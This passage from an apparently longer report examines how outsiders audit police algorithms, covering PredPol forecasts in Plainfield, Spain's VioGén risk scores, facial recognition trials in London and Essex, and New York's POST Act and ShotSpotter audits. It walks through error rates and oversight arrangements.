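| Share of forecasts that matched a crime | 0.6% | 0.1% |
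| Crimes reported | 139 | 116 |
| Crimes that a forecast matched | 20 | 8 |

Fewer than 100 of the 23,631 forecasts matched a crime, a rate below 0.5 per cent. This figure made the news, but it reflects the number of boxes as much as the software's skill. The city had only 336 reported crimes of the forecast types in those ten months, so even if each had fallen inside a different box, the success rate would have been about 1.4 per cent.

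The share of crimes that fell inside the boxes is more informative. Plainfield covers about six square miles, and the roughly nine boxes for robbery and assault in force at any moment covered at most 2 per cent of it. They contained 14 per cent of the robberies and assaults, about seven times what random boxes would have contained. The Markup's judgement that the software was only slightly better than "blindly throwing darts at a map" therefore seems too harsh for these crimes. For burglary the boxes did about twice as well as chance, but with only eight matches that could be luck. The Markup did not compare the forecasts with a plain map of past crimes, which might have done just as well.

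Predictions this accurate were still of little practical use. Officers would have had to visit about 179 boxes to be in the right place during the right shift for one robbery or assault. At 20 minutes a visit, the average in Plainfield's records, that would have taken about 60 hours of patrol, and the officers could still have missed the crime by several hours.

The test also could not show whether visits prevented crime. No crime followed in the 44 robbery and assault boxes that officers visited, but at a success rate of 0.6 per cent, none was likely even without a visit.

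Geolitica, formerly PredPol, did not respond. In The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), Captain David Guarino of the Plainfield police said of the software, "I don't believe we really used it that often, if at all." The contract listed a fee of $20,500 for the first year and $15,500 for the second, money he thought the department could have put towards its summer mentoring programme. The company's website quoted a retired Plainfield sergeant who said he trained more than 100 officers to use the forecasts, and who praised them. Guarino did not know how the sergeant had reached that conclusion.

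### How VioGén scores a woman's risk

VioGén dates from 2007 and covers all of Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country. When a woman reports a current or former partner, an officer fills in a form with 35 items, such as whether he has used a weapon or threatened to kill her. The software adds up the weights of the items that the officer marks as present:

$$S = \sum_i w_i x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if item $i$ is present and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is the item's weight. In the fourth version of the form, a total of up to 9.35 meant "unappreciated" risk, the lowest level. Above that, risk was low up to 21.89, medium up to 34.72, high up to 45.28 and extreme beyond 45.28. Since 2019 a second scale has estimated the risk that the man will kill her.

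The level determines what protection the police provide and how soon they reassess the case. They reassess extreme-risk cases within three days and low-risk cases every 60 days. Officers also send the scores to the prosecutors and judges who handle the woman's case, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020*. Officers can raise a level but not lower it, and a 2014 thesis found that they left it unchanged in 95 per cent of cases.

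*The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), which Eticas produced with the Ana Bella Foundation, is the main account of how the system treats women. Eticas had approached the interior ministry in 2018 and got a meeting only after a member of Congress helped. It offered to audit the system from the inside, free and in confidence. Officials received the idea well but never took it up, and the ministry never gave Eticas the data it requested. The ministry maintained that VioGén only makes recommendations. Eticas replied that officers who accept 95 per cent of recommendations are running an automated system, and that the law should require independent audits of it. Eticas sells audits, so it has an interest in that proposal, but the proposal is reasonable because people involved in developing VioGén had done most of the research on its accuracy.

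The audit drew on phone interviews with 31 women, a survey of seven lawyers, interviews with two representatives of the foundation, official statistics and a public court file on about 1,000 killings. In 2021, 45 per cent of active cases were at the lowest risk level and 42 per cent were at low risk. Eticas took the first figure to mean that the system dismisses nearly half of the women who ask for help. But the figure covers all open cases, including older ones that police have reassessed and ones that stay open because a court has ordered protection, so the share of women who get the lowest level on the day they report could be quite different.

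Eticas also argued that the system gives out only as many extreme scores as the police have the resources to handle. It cited a 2017 thesis in which one of the developers wrote that they considered available resources when setting the cut-off points. This is a fair criticism of how the developers set the levels, but it does not show that a budget cut would lower anyone's score, because the cut-offs stay the same until somebody revises the form.

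The interviews provided evidence that was not available from VioGén's database. More than 80 per cent of the women described problems with the questionnaire, and 35 per cent said that nobody had told them their score. One had an anxiety attack while answering and went to hospital. Another, a migrant, said police refused her complaint and told her to go back to her country. She travelled to another city, where officers accepted the complaint and the system rated her risk as high. If she had given up after the first attempt, an audit of the scores would have missed her case. The foundation recruited the women through its network, and Eticas acknowledges that they do not represent everyone who reports abuse.

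### Women whose partners killed them

Between 2009 and 2019, 126 women in the regions that VioGén covers were killed by a partner or former partner they had already reported. Another 347, or 73 per cent of all the women killed, had never made a report and so had no score. Eticas found that 71 of the 126 had no protection order and counted them as cases in which VioGén had failed to detect the danger.

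The court file does not contain the scores, so it does not support Eticas's conclusion that women without children received lower ones. Judges issue protection orders, and they may refuse one to a woman at high risk or grant one to a woman at low risk. Eticas accepts that the file reflects the whole system, including the judge. Of the women killed, 48 of the 100 with children had an order, compared with 6 of the 21 without children. That gap could easily be due to chance, and judges may have been more willing to protect mothers.

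Counting only the women who died can also make the system look less accurate than it is, because the police save some of the women it scored as high risk. Patrols cause a similar problem for crime forecasts. Suppose 100 men would kill their partners if nobody intervened, the system gives 80 of the women a high score, and the police save 60 of those 80. Of the 40 women who die, 20 had high scores, so the system seems to have identified half of the women in danger when it identified 80 per cent. Half of the dead would also have had high scores if the system had identified only half of the women and the police had saved nobody, so the killings alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

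The developers reported that the scale for killings picks out 84 per cent of the women at risk and wrongly flags 40 per cent of the others. Eticas did not dispute these figures but pointed out that they apply only to women who go to the police. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports a more basic objection from some victims' organisations, which say that a low score makes no sense because reporting an abuser may provoke him. The article concludes that only the far right thinks women would be better off without the system.

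### VioGén in 2026

VioGén had 106,992 active cases in November, up from 69,469 in 2021, according to Elia's *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección* (2026), which also reports that eight murdered women had restraining orders when they died. AIthropology Lab's *Quién carga con la prueba* (2026) reports that partners or former partners had killed 47 women that year by 25 November, and that 34 of the women (72 per cent) had no earlier complaint on record. Eticas found almost the same share for 2009 to 2019.

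In October, seven weeks before a general election, Madrid's regional government asked for an urgent review of VioGén and its algorithms. López Quiroga (2026), in *Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos*, reports that it objected that only 1 per cent of active cases were at high or extreme risk. The share in 2021 was also just under 1 per cent. A small share does not prove that the scores are too low. One per cent of all Spain's active cases would be about 1,070, far more than the 13 women killed this year whose partners were already the subject of a complaint. The important question is whether those 13 were among the high-risk cases, and the ministry holds the scores.

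On 1 December the acting interior minister, Fernando Grande-Marlaska, announced a new police risk assessment for the current version, VioGén II, with indicators for digital harassment and economic control, according to RTVE's *Maslaska defiende que la violencia machista es una "realidad"* (2026). *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* (Borraz, 2026) reports that the ministry was preparing it after studying dozens of murders and attempted murders, and that the next government will have to introduce it. In 2022 the women and lawyers Eticas consulted had complained that the form gave too little weight to psychological abuse and to stalking through social media. The new indicators address much the same complaint, though there is no sign that the audit prompted them.

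### What access would have added

Outsiders who had the forecasts could measure where they fell, who lived there and how often a reported crime followed. They could learn about refused complaints and badly explained forms by talking to the people affected. They could not find out what officers did because of a forecast or a score, except in Plainfield, where officers did almost nothing in response. They also could not estimate what would have happened without the system.

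The Spanish ministry could make that estimate without denying anyone protection, although researchers who worked on VioGén data considered a control group impossible for legal and ethical reasons. It could compare women just either side of a cut-off, as the Los Angeles police could have done with the people ranked twelfth and thirteenth for LASER's lists. Under the fourth version of the form, a woman with 21.8 points was classed as low risk and one with 22 as medium risk, which brings more police protection. An outsider would need each woman's score and later police reports to make the comparison.

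The ministry has better reasons than PredPol's company to keep its data private, because a leaked VioGén file could help a violent man find his former partner, while a leaked map of forecast boxes identifies nobody. This risk is a reason not to publish the records, but a much weaker reason to stop approved researchers from studying them under supervision, with names and addresses removed.

| | The Markup and Gizmodo | Eticas and the Ana Bella Foundation |
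|---|---|---|
| Who appointed the assessor? | Nobody | Nobody, after the ministry left Eticas' offer of an audit unanswered |
| Who paid? | Their own organisations; The Markup relies partly on donations | Eticas, as part of its own series of outside audits |
| What data could it see? | Forecasts from an open server; census figures; the police records that some forces released | Interviews, a lawyers' survey, official statistics and a court file on killings; no individual scores |
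| Who could read the result? | Anyone; The Markup also published its code and data for Plainfield | Anyone |
| What changed? | The server closed to the public; several forces had already dropped the software | No change that anyone has traced to the audit |

Wired reported in September 2023 that Geolitica would close at the end of the year, though the company did not announce this on its website. The report came days before the Plainfield test was published, so the test cannot have caused the closure. Geolitica's engineers went to SoundThinking, the maker of the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, and its customers moved to SoundThinking's own patrol software. SoundThinking said it had not bought the forecasting code.

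## England and Wales: university studies, an ethics committee and a court ruling

Spain's interior ministry never gave Eticas the data it asked for, but London's Metropolitan Police let two University of Essex academics sit in its control rooms during trials of live facial recognition. The technology uses cameras to compare passing faces with a watchlist of people the police want to find. Their report, *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019), describes the last six of the force's ten trials.

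Facial recognition does not forecast crime, but like a risk score, it gives officers a reason to approach a particular person, who may be the wrong one.

### From a face to a stop

The software turns each passing face into a digital signature and compares it with those on the watchlist. If two are similar enough, it sends an alert showing both pictures. Officers in a control room decide whether they believe the match. If they do, they ask colleagues on the street to stop the person and check their identity.

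The researchers attended briefings and planning meetings, and the force never refused their requests to speak to staff. A public research council funded the work. The researchers and the force's technical evaluators agreed on a single set of statistics, so the later argument was about which ratios to calculate from them.

The system produced 46 alerts in the six trials. The researchers left out three that came before the street officers were in position and one that repeated an earlier match. Of the remaining 42, control-room officers rejected 16. Officers tried to stop the other 26 people and lost four of them in the crowd. The system had correctly identified 8 of the 22 people they stopped and misidentified the other 14.

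### Two error rates from the same alerts

Between 33 per cent (14 of 42) and 81 per cent (34 of 42) of the system's alerts were false. Newspapers reported that the system was wrong 81 per cent of the time, and Davies (2019), in *Over 80% of facial recognition suspects flagged by London's Met Police*, wrote that this share of the people flagged were innocent. That figure counts every alert as false except the eight confirmed by an identity check. But officers never checked the identity of the 16 people they rejected or the four they lost, and some of those may have been on the watchlist. The true share was probably near the top of the range, because most of the matches that officers believed turned out to be wrong.

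Police prefer to divide false alerts by all the faces scanned, which gives a very small rate. For example, if the cameras had scanned 34,000 faces during the six trials (an invented figure) and all 34 unconfirmed alerts were false, the rate would be 0.1%.

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How often does a passer-by set off a false alert? | 34 of 34,000 faces | 0.1% |
| How often is an alert unconfirmed? | 34 of 42 alerts | 81% |
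| How often do control-room officers reject an alert? | 16 of 42 alerts | 38% |
| How often do officers stop the wrong person? | 14 of 22 stops | 64% |

All four answers are correct. The first matters to someone deciding whether to walk past the cameras, and the second to an officer deciding whether to act on an alert. Cardiff University researchers used the third when they evaluated South Wales Police's trials, which the Home Office had required as a condition of its funding. Their method counts an alert as correct if officers believed it, so the alerts that led officers to wrongly stop 14 Londoners would count as correct.

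The share of false alerts depends heavily on how many people on the watchlist walk past. If $p$ is their share of the crowd, $t$ is the chance that the system recognises one of them, and $f$ is the chance that it flags anybody else, then

$$\text{share of alerts that are false} = \frac{f(1-p)}{f(1-p) + tp}$$

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, later found that the software Essex Police use detects 89 per cent of people on the watchlist ($t$) and wrongly flags 0.017 per cent of other people ($f$). If 10 of 100,000 passers-by are on the watchlist, the system finds about 9 of them and wrongly flags 17 other people, so 65 per cent of alerts are false. If 100 are on it, the system finds 89 and still wrongly flags about 17 others, so only 16 per cent of alerts are false. The software is equally accurate in both cases, so a force can reduce the share of false alerts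 by choosing its location well. An assessor therefore needs to report both that share and the software's error rates.

None of these rates shows how many people on the watchlist walked past without an alert. To measure that, the assessor must know who was in the crowd. The Metropolitan Police put pictures of its own staff on a second list for this purpose. Police in Berlin used volunteers. Doing the same in London would also have avoided a problem that Fussey and Murray saw there. An officer may treat someone who avoids the cameras as suspicious, even though that person is declining to take part in a research trial.

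The researchers also found that staff had to assemble the watchlists by hand from several databases, so some entries were out of date. Officers stopped people over serious offences that the courts had already dealt with, then arrested them for lesser ones that would probably not have put them on the list. The force had no clear plan for testing whether the cameras were useful to the police. The eight correct matches in six trials do not show how many of those people officers would have found without the cameras.

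The report concluded that a court might very well find the trials unlawful. According to Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, the force declined to reply to a draft, then attacked the findings once they were public.

### The Bridges ruling

A year later, the Court of Appeal settled part of the question for another force in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020). Edward Bridges had challenged South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition, partly on the basis of the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their decisions affect people of different races and sexes, among other groups.

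The judges agreed that the force had breached the duty because it had never tried to satisfy itself, "either directly or by way of independent verification", that its software had no unacceptable bias. They did not find that the software was biased, and they refused to choose between two witnesses who disagreed about it. The manufacturer, citing commercial confidentiality, had refused to disclose the details needed for a test. The Court of Appeal thought this understandable but said it did not excuse the force, because a public body cannot delegate the duty.

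The ruling matters to people who suspect a police algorithm is unfair, since they rarely have the means to prove it. Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, saw the central issue as whether the government or the person affected should have to test for discrimination. Under the ruling, the police must test first. If the evidence does not exist, they must get it, and this duty continues for as long as they use the system.

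The ruling leaves a force a good deal of freedom. The equality duty governs how a public body makes a decision but does not dictate the result, as Goudie (2020) explains in *PSED*. The words "either directly" also allow a force to test its own software, and the duty to be satisfied does not require the force to publish the test.

### Two laboratories test one system in Essex

Essex Police started using live facial recognition in August 2024. According to its equality assessment (Essex Police, February 2026), the force's evidence for the equality duty included US government test results that the supplier had provided during the purchase. Big Brother Watch (2026), a civil liberties group, says it warned Essex Police about a year before the pause that the force had not checked the software's accuracy. The group also says the cameras had scanned 2.5 million faces by the time of the pause.

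Essex Police then commissioned two studies with the Home Office and the national body for police chiefs, and describes them in *Live Facial Recognition* (2026).

| | University of Cambridge | National Physical Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Method | 188 actors | Footage from its 2022 tests for the London and South Wales forces |
| People on the watchlist whom the system recognised | Just over half | 89% |
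| False alerts | Extremely rare | About 1 in 5,700 |
| Bias | Black people significantly more likely to be recognised | A difference, but not a statistically significant one |

The Cambridge study found that the software was better at recognising Black people who were on the watchlist. Most critics of facial recognition describe a different bias, in which the software wrongly flags one group more than another, but neither study found a large difference of that kind. Suppose 100 Black people and 100 White people on the list walk past the cameras, and the system recognises 60 of the first group and 45 of the second. Officers will arrest more Black people, although equal numbers from each group walked past.

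The force paused its use of the cameras after the Cambridge study. *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, by Wilding and Booth, reports that the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, made the pause public in March 2026. The force had discussed both results with its ethics advisers in November 2025. According to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025), the advisers told it not to ignore either study, to bring the two teams together to explain the difference, and to plan regular tests.

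The force now says it can use the system fairly at a threshold of 55, the similarity score above which the software sends an alert. The National Physical Laboratory found no significant bias at that setting. But the Cambridge researchers had also tested it at 55, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, so the choice of threshold does not obviously resolve the disagreement. The supplier has also changed the software since the studies, so they may no longer describe the version in use, as happened with Chicago's list.

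Essex Police adds that its records of past alerts, stops and arrests showed no racial disparity. This check could hardly have found the problem that Cambridge reported, because there is no record of a person the cameras fail to recognise. The force could estimate the disparity by comparing the people it found with those on its watchlists, but it does not routinely record the race of people on the lists.

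Biometric Update reports that since resuming, the force has scanned about 353,000 faces in 22 deployments, which led to 173 alerts, 143 interventions and 57 arrests. There is no comparison with what the same officers would have achieved without the cameras. Big Brother Watch cites a Cambridge study that found no noticeable effect on crime.

### When officers choose the face

Tests of the software cannot show whether officers choose fairly whom to scan. South Wales Police, the force that lost the Bridges case, also lets officers photograph a person with a smartphone and search for a match. In 2025 officers scanned 257 adults and 14 children this way. Ethnic minority people made up 24 per cent of those selected, compared with about 7 per cent of residents and 11 per cent of people arrested in the area. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026)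 relays these figures from the Guardian, and Big Brother Watch obtained them through a freedom of information request.

Measured against the resident population, people from ethnic minorities were about four times as likely as White people to have their faces scanned. Measured against arrests, they were about two and a half times as likely, whereas the gap for LASER's list in Los Angeles disappeared with that benchmark. The force said it was reviewing its approach.

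In a third use of the technology, police search for a face from a photograph or video after a crime. The national police inspectorate examined this in November 2026 and found that some investigators did not know that a match is only a lead that needs further checks, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). In a small number of cases, officers had relied too heavily on a match and taken inappropriate action. Inspectors also found that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that some users had uploaded blurred pictures.

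### The committee that published a coding error

West Midlands Police has a standing ethics committee that reviews its data projects, often before they are built. In 2020 its members included academics and a defence lawyer. The committee votes on each proposal, choosing from a fixed set of outcomes such as approval with minor or major changes, or a request for more information. It can only advise, but the chief constable and the elected commissioner who oversees the force have agreed to respond publicly. The committee's agendas, papers and minutes are on the commissioner's website (West Midlands PCC).

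In November 2019 the committee reviewed a tool from the National Data Analytics Solution (NDAS), a project of nine police organisations, including West Midlands Police. The tool was meant to predict who would commit a first serious offence with a gun or knife, and it could give a risk score to everybody known to the police. It used data from four forces. NDAS (2019) told the committee that the tool's precision was 73 per cent, meaning that it was correct about 73 of every 100 people it flagged.

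Four months later, NDAS's *National Data Analytics Solution Submission to WMP Ethics Committee, March 2020* (2020) reported a coding error in the definition of the training data, the past cases from which the software learned, that made the tool "unviable". With the data available, the team could not identify people before their first offence with any degree of precision. Futurism, drawing on Wired, puts the corrected figure at under 20 per cent, meaning that more than 80 of every 100 people whom police might have visited or watched would have been wrong predictions.

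The developers found the error while preparing the tool for use. The committee worked from written papers and presentations and could hardly have found a mistake in the code, but it made the failure public by publishing its papers. Otherwise, the forces could have dropped the tool quietly, and outsiders might only ever have seen the 73 per cent figure.

NDAS wanted to look for another way to predict violence, but committee members replied that it should first find out why this one had failed and whether police data could support such predictions at all. By November 2021 the work was on hold, according to NDAS (2021).

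West Midlands Police's *Ethics Committee* (2020) includes replies to the committee about a second tool, which searched police records for signs of modern slavery. One member wanted a firm commitment that the results would not go to immigration authorities, but the project team said it could not guarantee this. Members also wanted legal advice from outside the police, but the team saw no reason to pay for it.

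The team also gave a confusing account of the tool's accuracy. It said the tool had a recall (the share of true cases it finds) of 60.6 per cent and missed 17.02 per cent of cases. That recall means the tool misses 39.4 per cent of true cases, so the 17.02 per cent is probably a share of some other total. The committee recommended that future accounts give plain counts of the people the tool looks at, those it flags, those it flags wrongly and the true cases it misses.

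The committee's minutes also show forces abandoning ideas early. In July 2020 the police data laboratory reported that records of community tension could not predict violence and stopped the project. At the same meeting, members declined to approve a knife-crime forecast until they had seen checks for bias and learned what officers would do with the predictions (West Midlands Police Ethics Committee, 2020). The laboratory later built a knife-crime model, which the College of Policing lists as a way to inform patrols.

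### Models without minutes

Avon and Somerset Police, in the south-west of England, built at least 23 predictive models with far less outside scrutiny. Its ethics committee warned in 2016 that the force must tell the public how it used them, but does not appear to have discussed the subject after 2017. The force says on its website that a dedicated ethics group reviews each data project, but the group has never met. The force says this is because no model has raised an ethical issue. This arrangement relies on developers to notice problems in their own models, which they are less likely to do than outsiders.

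In *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn't be trusted*, Wilding and Burgess report that they obtained more than 36,000 performance scores for 13 models through records requests and gave them to Eticas. For over three years, fewer than one in ten of the people a burglary model flagged as high risk went on to offend. The force replied that it had never used this model and that an automatic process had kept producing the scores.

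Two other models scored children in Bristol for their risk of sexual or criminal exploitation. Council staff stopped trusting them after the police dropped the council's data and used only police records, and stopped using them around 2023. A review that the council commissioned could not test the models because nobody could find the code or a list of the variables. Neither the council nor the police seems to have kept a record of the decision to stop. A child harmed by a score would have almost no way to find out.

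The model in the force's Offender Management App is still in use. It identifies a third of the people who go on to offend, and a quarter of the people it flags do not go on to offend. Expressed in plain counts, as the West Midlands committee recommended, this means that if 900 people went on to offend, the model would flag 400 people, 100 of them wrongly, and miss 600 who offended. The force says it is looking for an independent party to review its models.

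### Who assessed the British systems

| | Fussey and Murray | Cambridge and the National Physical Laboratory | West Midlands committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appointed the assessor? | The university researchers, by agreement with the police | Essex Police, with national police and government bodies | The force and its elected commissioner |
| Who paid? | A public research council | The bodies that commissioned the studies | The public, through the commissioner's office |
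| What data could it see? | Control rooms, meetings, documents and the result of every alert | The software, tested on actors and recorded footage | Papers and presentations; no code |
| Who could read the result? | Anyone | Anyone, after a delay | Anyone |
| What changed? | The force kept using the cameras | The force paused, had the software changed and resumed | The failure of the violence tool became public |

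### New plans for oversight

In November 2026, the Metropolitan Police began another facial recognition pilot, which lets officers photograph people without their consent. StopWatch UK (*November 2026*, 2026) objects that Parliament has not yet passed a law on the technology. In August, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and seven other campaign groups had asked Nottinghamshire Police to halt a planned rollout (Collings, *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police to Halt*, 2026).

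The Metropolitan Police also wrote a data protection impact assessment for its pilot of Foundry, a data-analysis product from Palantir, whose software was used for LASER. Such an assessment sets out the risks of using personal data and how the organisation will reduce them. Computer Weekly's *Met Palantir pilot* (2026) found gaps in the assessment's treatment of surveillance, transparency and consultation with staff. As with the rights assessment under the EU's AI Act, the police assess themselves. Fussey and Murray had found similar weaknesses in the force's assessments of facial recognition. The force had voluntarily published some of these assessments, so critics could at least read them.

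The College of Policing, which sets standards for forces in England and Wales, is examining about 100 AI tools already in use. Its chief executive, Andy Marsh, who led Avon and Somerset Police while it was building its models, wants to test the tools rigorously and then spread the good ones "like wildfire". A national body could afford better tests than most forces. It could also run one trial across many forces, which would solve the problem of too few crimes that undermined the Shreveport trial. But the College would have a reason to pass the tools because its job is also to spread them.

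The government also plans a National Police Service that would buy technology for every force. It argues in its white paper that forces are "radically under-utilising" technology and data. The House of Commons Home Affairs Committee is examining the plan and the safeguards it needs, and the deadline for evidence is 3 February 2027 (UK Parliament, *Technology in policing*).

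## New York: police impact statements checked by an inspector

London's Metropolitan Police chose to publish some of its assessments of facial recognition, but New York City's police must publish a statement on each surveillance technology they use. The Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act, which the city council passed in June 2020, created this duty and requires a separate city office to check whether the police follow their statements. The act covers equipment and software that handle sound, video, location, biometric and similar data, from licence-plate readers to drones.

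The inspector general for the New York City Police Department (NYPD) checks the impact statements. The office belongs to the city's Department of Investigation, so the police commissioner does not control it. Its recommendations are non-binding, according to the NYPD's website, but the police must respond to each report within 90 days.

### What a statement must contain

The police must post a draft "impact and use policy" at least 90 days before they first use a new technology. The public then has 45 days to comment, and the police have another 45 to post a final version. For technologies already in use, they had 180 days to produce drafts.

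The New York City Department of Investigation's *An Assessment of NYPD's Response to the POST Act* (2022), the inspector's first report on the law, lists the ten topics that impact statements must cover. The police must describe what the technology can do, the rules for using it (including whether officers need a court's permission), and how they secure, keep and share the data. They must also explain how the public can access the data, what training staff need and how the force checks its own compliance. Finally, they must report any tests of health and safety effects and any "potentially disparate impacts" on groups protected by the city's human rights law. Unlike Selbst's proposed impact statement, the Act does not require the police to measure how well a tool works or compare it with alternatives.

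The police posted 36 drafts on 11 January 2021 and received 7,819 comments. They classed 95 per cent of these as potential spam, and the rest were identical letters from templates on two campaign groups' websites. Three police lawyers reviewed the comments. One objection was that the drafts used the terms "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", which have no standard definition. The police deleted the terms in response, so the final versions contained less information on this point than the drafts.

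### An audit that the inspector could not carry out

Each year the inspector is supposed to assess whether the police follow their statements and to describe any breaches. The inspector did not do this in the first report, judging the statements too general to check. Many used identical wording that did not identify which agencies could see the data or how long the police kept it. Almost no act of sharing can breach a statement that only says the police may share data with unnamed agencies. The inspector found no complaint from 2021 that alleged a breach. This may be because the police followed every statement, or because the statements were too general for people to identify breaches.

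The section on unequal effects was weak for a different reason. The Act required the section to cover the effects of the *policy*, and a policy can treat everyone alike while the technology misidentifies one group more often than another. Only five of the 36 statements discussed the effects of the technology.

The police had also grouped several tools under a single statement. They said they were short of time, many of the tools did the same thing, and the Act did not require an inventory. The inspector objected that the police could add a new tool to an existing group and start using it without the 90 days' notice. It was unclear which statements governed Digidog, a remote-controlled robot whose abilities overlapped with several groups.

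Even so, the inspector concluded that the police had largely complied with the Act. Much of the fault lay in the law, which required little. In Seattle, whose surveillance law is stricter, the police report on licence-plate readers ran to 353 pages.

The inspector made 15 recommendations. According to S.T.O.P. (2023), a New York privacy group, the police were still rejecting more than 93 per cent of them the following March, which would be 14 of the 15.

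In May 2024 the New York City Department of Investigation published a second report, on five tools the police had introduced in 2023. The police had issued no new impact statement for any of them. They maintained that new tools were only "enhancements" of technologies they had already covered, according to City & State (2024). The inspector found that one of the five, Digidog, needed its own statement. It agreed with the police about the other four, including a satellite tracker and a biometric phone app, but found that the additions to the old statements left out required information.

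A third report, in December 2024, compared the police's statement on drones with how officers used them. The statement was wrong about who supervised the flights and how officers kept flight logs, and it omitted several of the drones' capabilities, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Findings from DOI's 2024 report on NYPD's drone program* (2025). An outsider can find such errors only if the police have made specific written claims.

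### The 2025 amendments

In April 2025 the council passed three bills that closed many of these gaps. The main one, the New York City Council's *A Local Law to amend the administrative code* (2025), requires the police to describe the unequal effects of the technology as well as those of the policy. Tools that differ in function now need separate statements, so a drone camera and a camera on a robot can no longer share one. The police must also name the outside bodies that can see the data, and must name each product and its maker unless this would endanger people or an investigation.

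A second bill lets the Department of Investigation demand an itemised list of the police's surveillance tools. The third requires a published policy on facial recognition and regular audits of its use, according to the New York City Council's *City Council Passes Expanded POST Act Legislative Package* (2025).

The police rewrote all their impact statements in February 2026. The inspector then reclassified eight of the first report's recommendations that the police had rejected. The police had now carried out three, partly carried out three and accepted two in principle, according to *DOI's Office of the Inspector General* (2026), the New York City Department of Investigation's annual report on the police. The police still refuse to set up a working group with council members and outside experts. The inspector's advice had achieved little by itself, but it gave the council a list of defects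 to correct.

The latest audit, released on 17 November 2026, covered facial recognition. The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* says the audit found that the police largely comply with the Act but have gaps in training, oversight and record keeping. CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026), an article by a firm that sells face-comparison software, reports that the police ran about 26,000 searches and that about 8,700 of them skipped a supervisor's check. The inspector could not produce this kind of count in 2022. The police said they were reviewing the report.

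### Describing effects and measuring them

A missed check is a breach of procedure, but it does not show how many of those searches led officers to the wrong person. Neither the original Act nor the amended one requires anyone to find out. The police must describe a technology's possible effects but do not have to count the effects it actually has.

Suppose that detectives use facial recognition to arrest 100 people in one year. A statement that warned of possible misidentification would meet the law whether none, ten or 50 of them were innocent. Auditors could find that supervisors had checked every search and still not learn how many innocent people were arrested.

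The NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026) shows how the police can meet the requirement. In November 2023 they revised the section on unequal effects to reflect findings of "major improvements in the accuracy of the technology". Greater accuracy is welcome but, as in South Wales, it does not show whether officers choose fairly whom to search for. It also does not show how often the resulting arrests are wrong. The Legal Aid Society, which defends people who cannot afford a lawyer, has seen seven wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in five years. The true number may be higher, because the Society sees only the cases that reach its lawyers.

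The amended law requires the police to search every year for research on physical hazards from their equipment, and it specifies internet keyword searches. It has no such requirement for research on wrongful arrests, stops or crime.

The inspector has a general power to study police practices and could measure these effects without a new law, but the office has few staff. It had about 10 in May 2026, down from 37 in 2017, according to Hoodline's *Mamdani's NYPD Watchdog Runs On Fumes As Oversight Office Shrivels* (2026), which summarises reporting by Streetsblog. The office published two reports in 2025. One was about senior officers' social media posts. The other followed up on the police's gang database and found that the police still needed to explain what evidence justifies adding a person to it.

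### A gunshot detector with a flattering score

The city comptroller, an elected official who audits city agencies, took a different approach to ShotSpotter, a system that uses more than 2,000 microphones around New York to listen for gunfire. Software classifies each loud noise, and an employee of the company, SoundThinking, has about a minute to confirm or change the classification. If the employee decides it was a gunshot, the police get an alert on their phones and go to the place. By June 2023 the police had paid $45.4 million for the service. The comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, published in June 2024, used police records to work out what these alerts led to.

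The police already had a performance measure in their contract:

$$\text{score} = \frac{A}{A + M + D}$$

Here $A$ is the number of alerts sent in a month, $M$ is the number of shootings the sensors missed, and $D$ is the number that the system or its reviewers wrongly dismissed as some other noise. The company had to score at least 90 per cent or give back part of its fee.

This formula does not penalise false alarms, because it counts every alert as a success. In February 2022 the system sent 105 alerts in Manhattan, missed 25 shootings and dismissed five, for a score of 78 per cent. If it had also sent 165 alerts about car backfires, it would have scored 270 out of 300, or 90 per cent, and met the target.

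Even with this generous formula, Manhattan fell short in 30 of the 41 months from August 2019 to December 2022. In 2022 the system missed or dismissed 213 shootings there that the police learned of in other ways. The company blamed street noise and dense buildings, and moved and replaced sensors in Harlem. In the first half of 2023 every borough scored above 90 per cent.

The auditors then calculated the share of alerts that were confirmed as shootings. It was 20 per cent in July 2022, 17 per cent in September 2022, and between 8 and 13 per cent in each month from January to June 2023. They had picked July 2022 because it had the lowest contract score, yet it had the highest share of confirmed alerts of any sampled month. One month is weak evidence, but a measure that rewards extra alerts could easily produce this pattern.

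### What an unconfirmed alert means

The police rejected confirmed shootings as a measure, arguing that officers often find nothing at the scene of real gunfire and that evidence may turn up later. Urgent Communications' *New York joins cities questioning ShotSpotter costs, benefits* reports that the company also complained that the audit used the wrong metrics.

They have a point, as the figures for June 2023 show.

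| Result of the alert | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% |
| Unfounded, such as firecrackers | 47 | 5% |
| Unconfirmed | 771 | 82% |
| Total | 940 | 100% |

Between 13 and 95 per cent of alerts could have been real gunfire, depending on how many of the unconfirmed alerts were real. Brad Lander, then the comptroller, ignored this uncertainty in February 2025 when he said in the New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025) that the system sent officers to "car backfires and other loud noises nearly 87 percent of the time". His auditors had established this for only 5 per cent of the June alerts.

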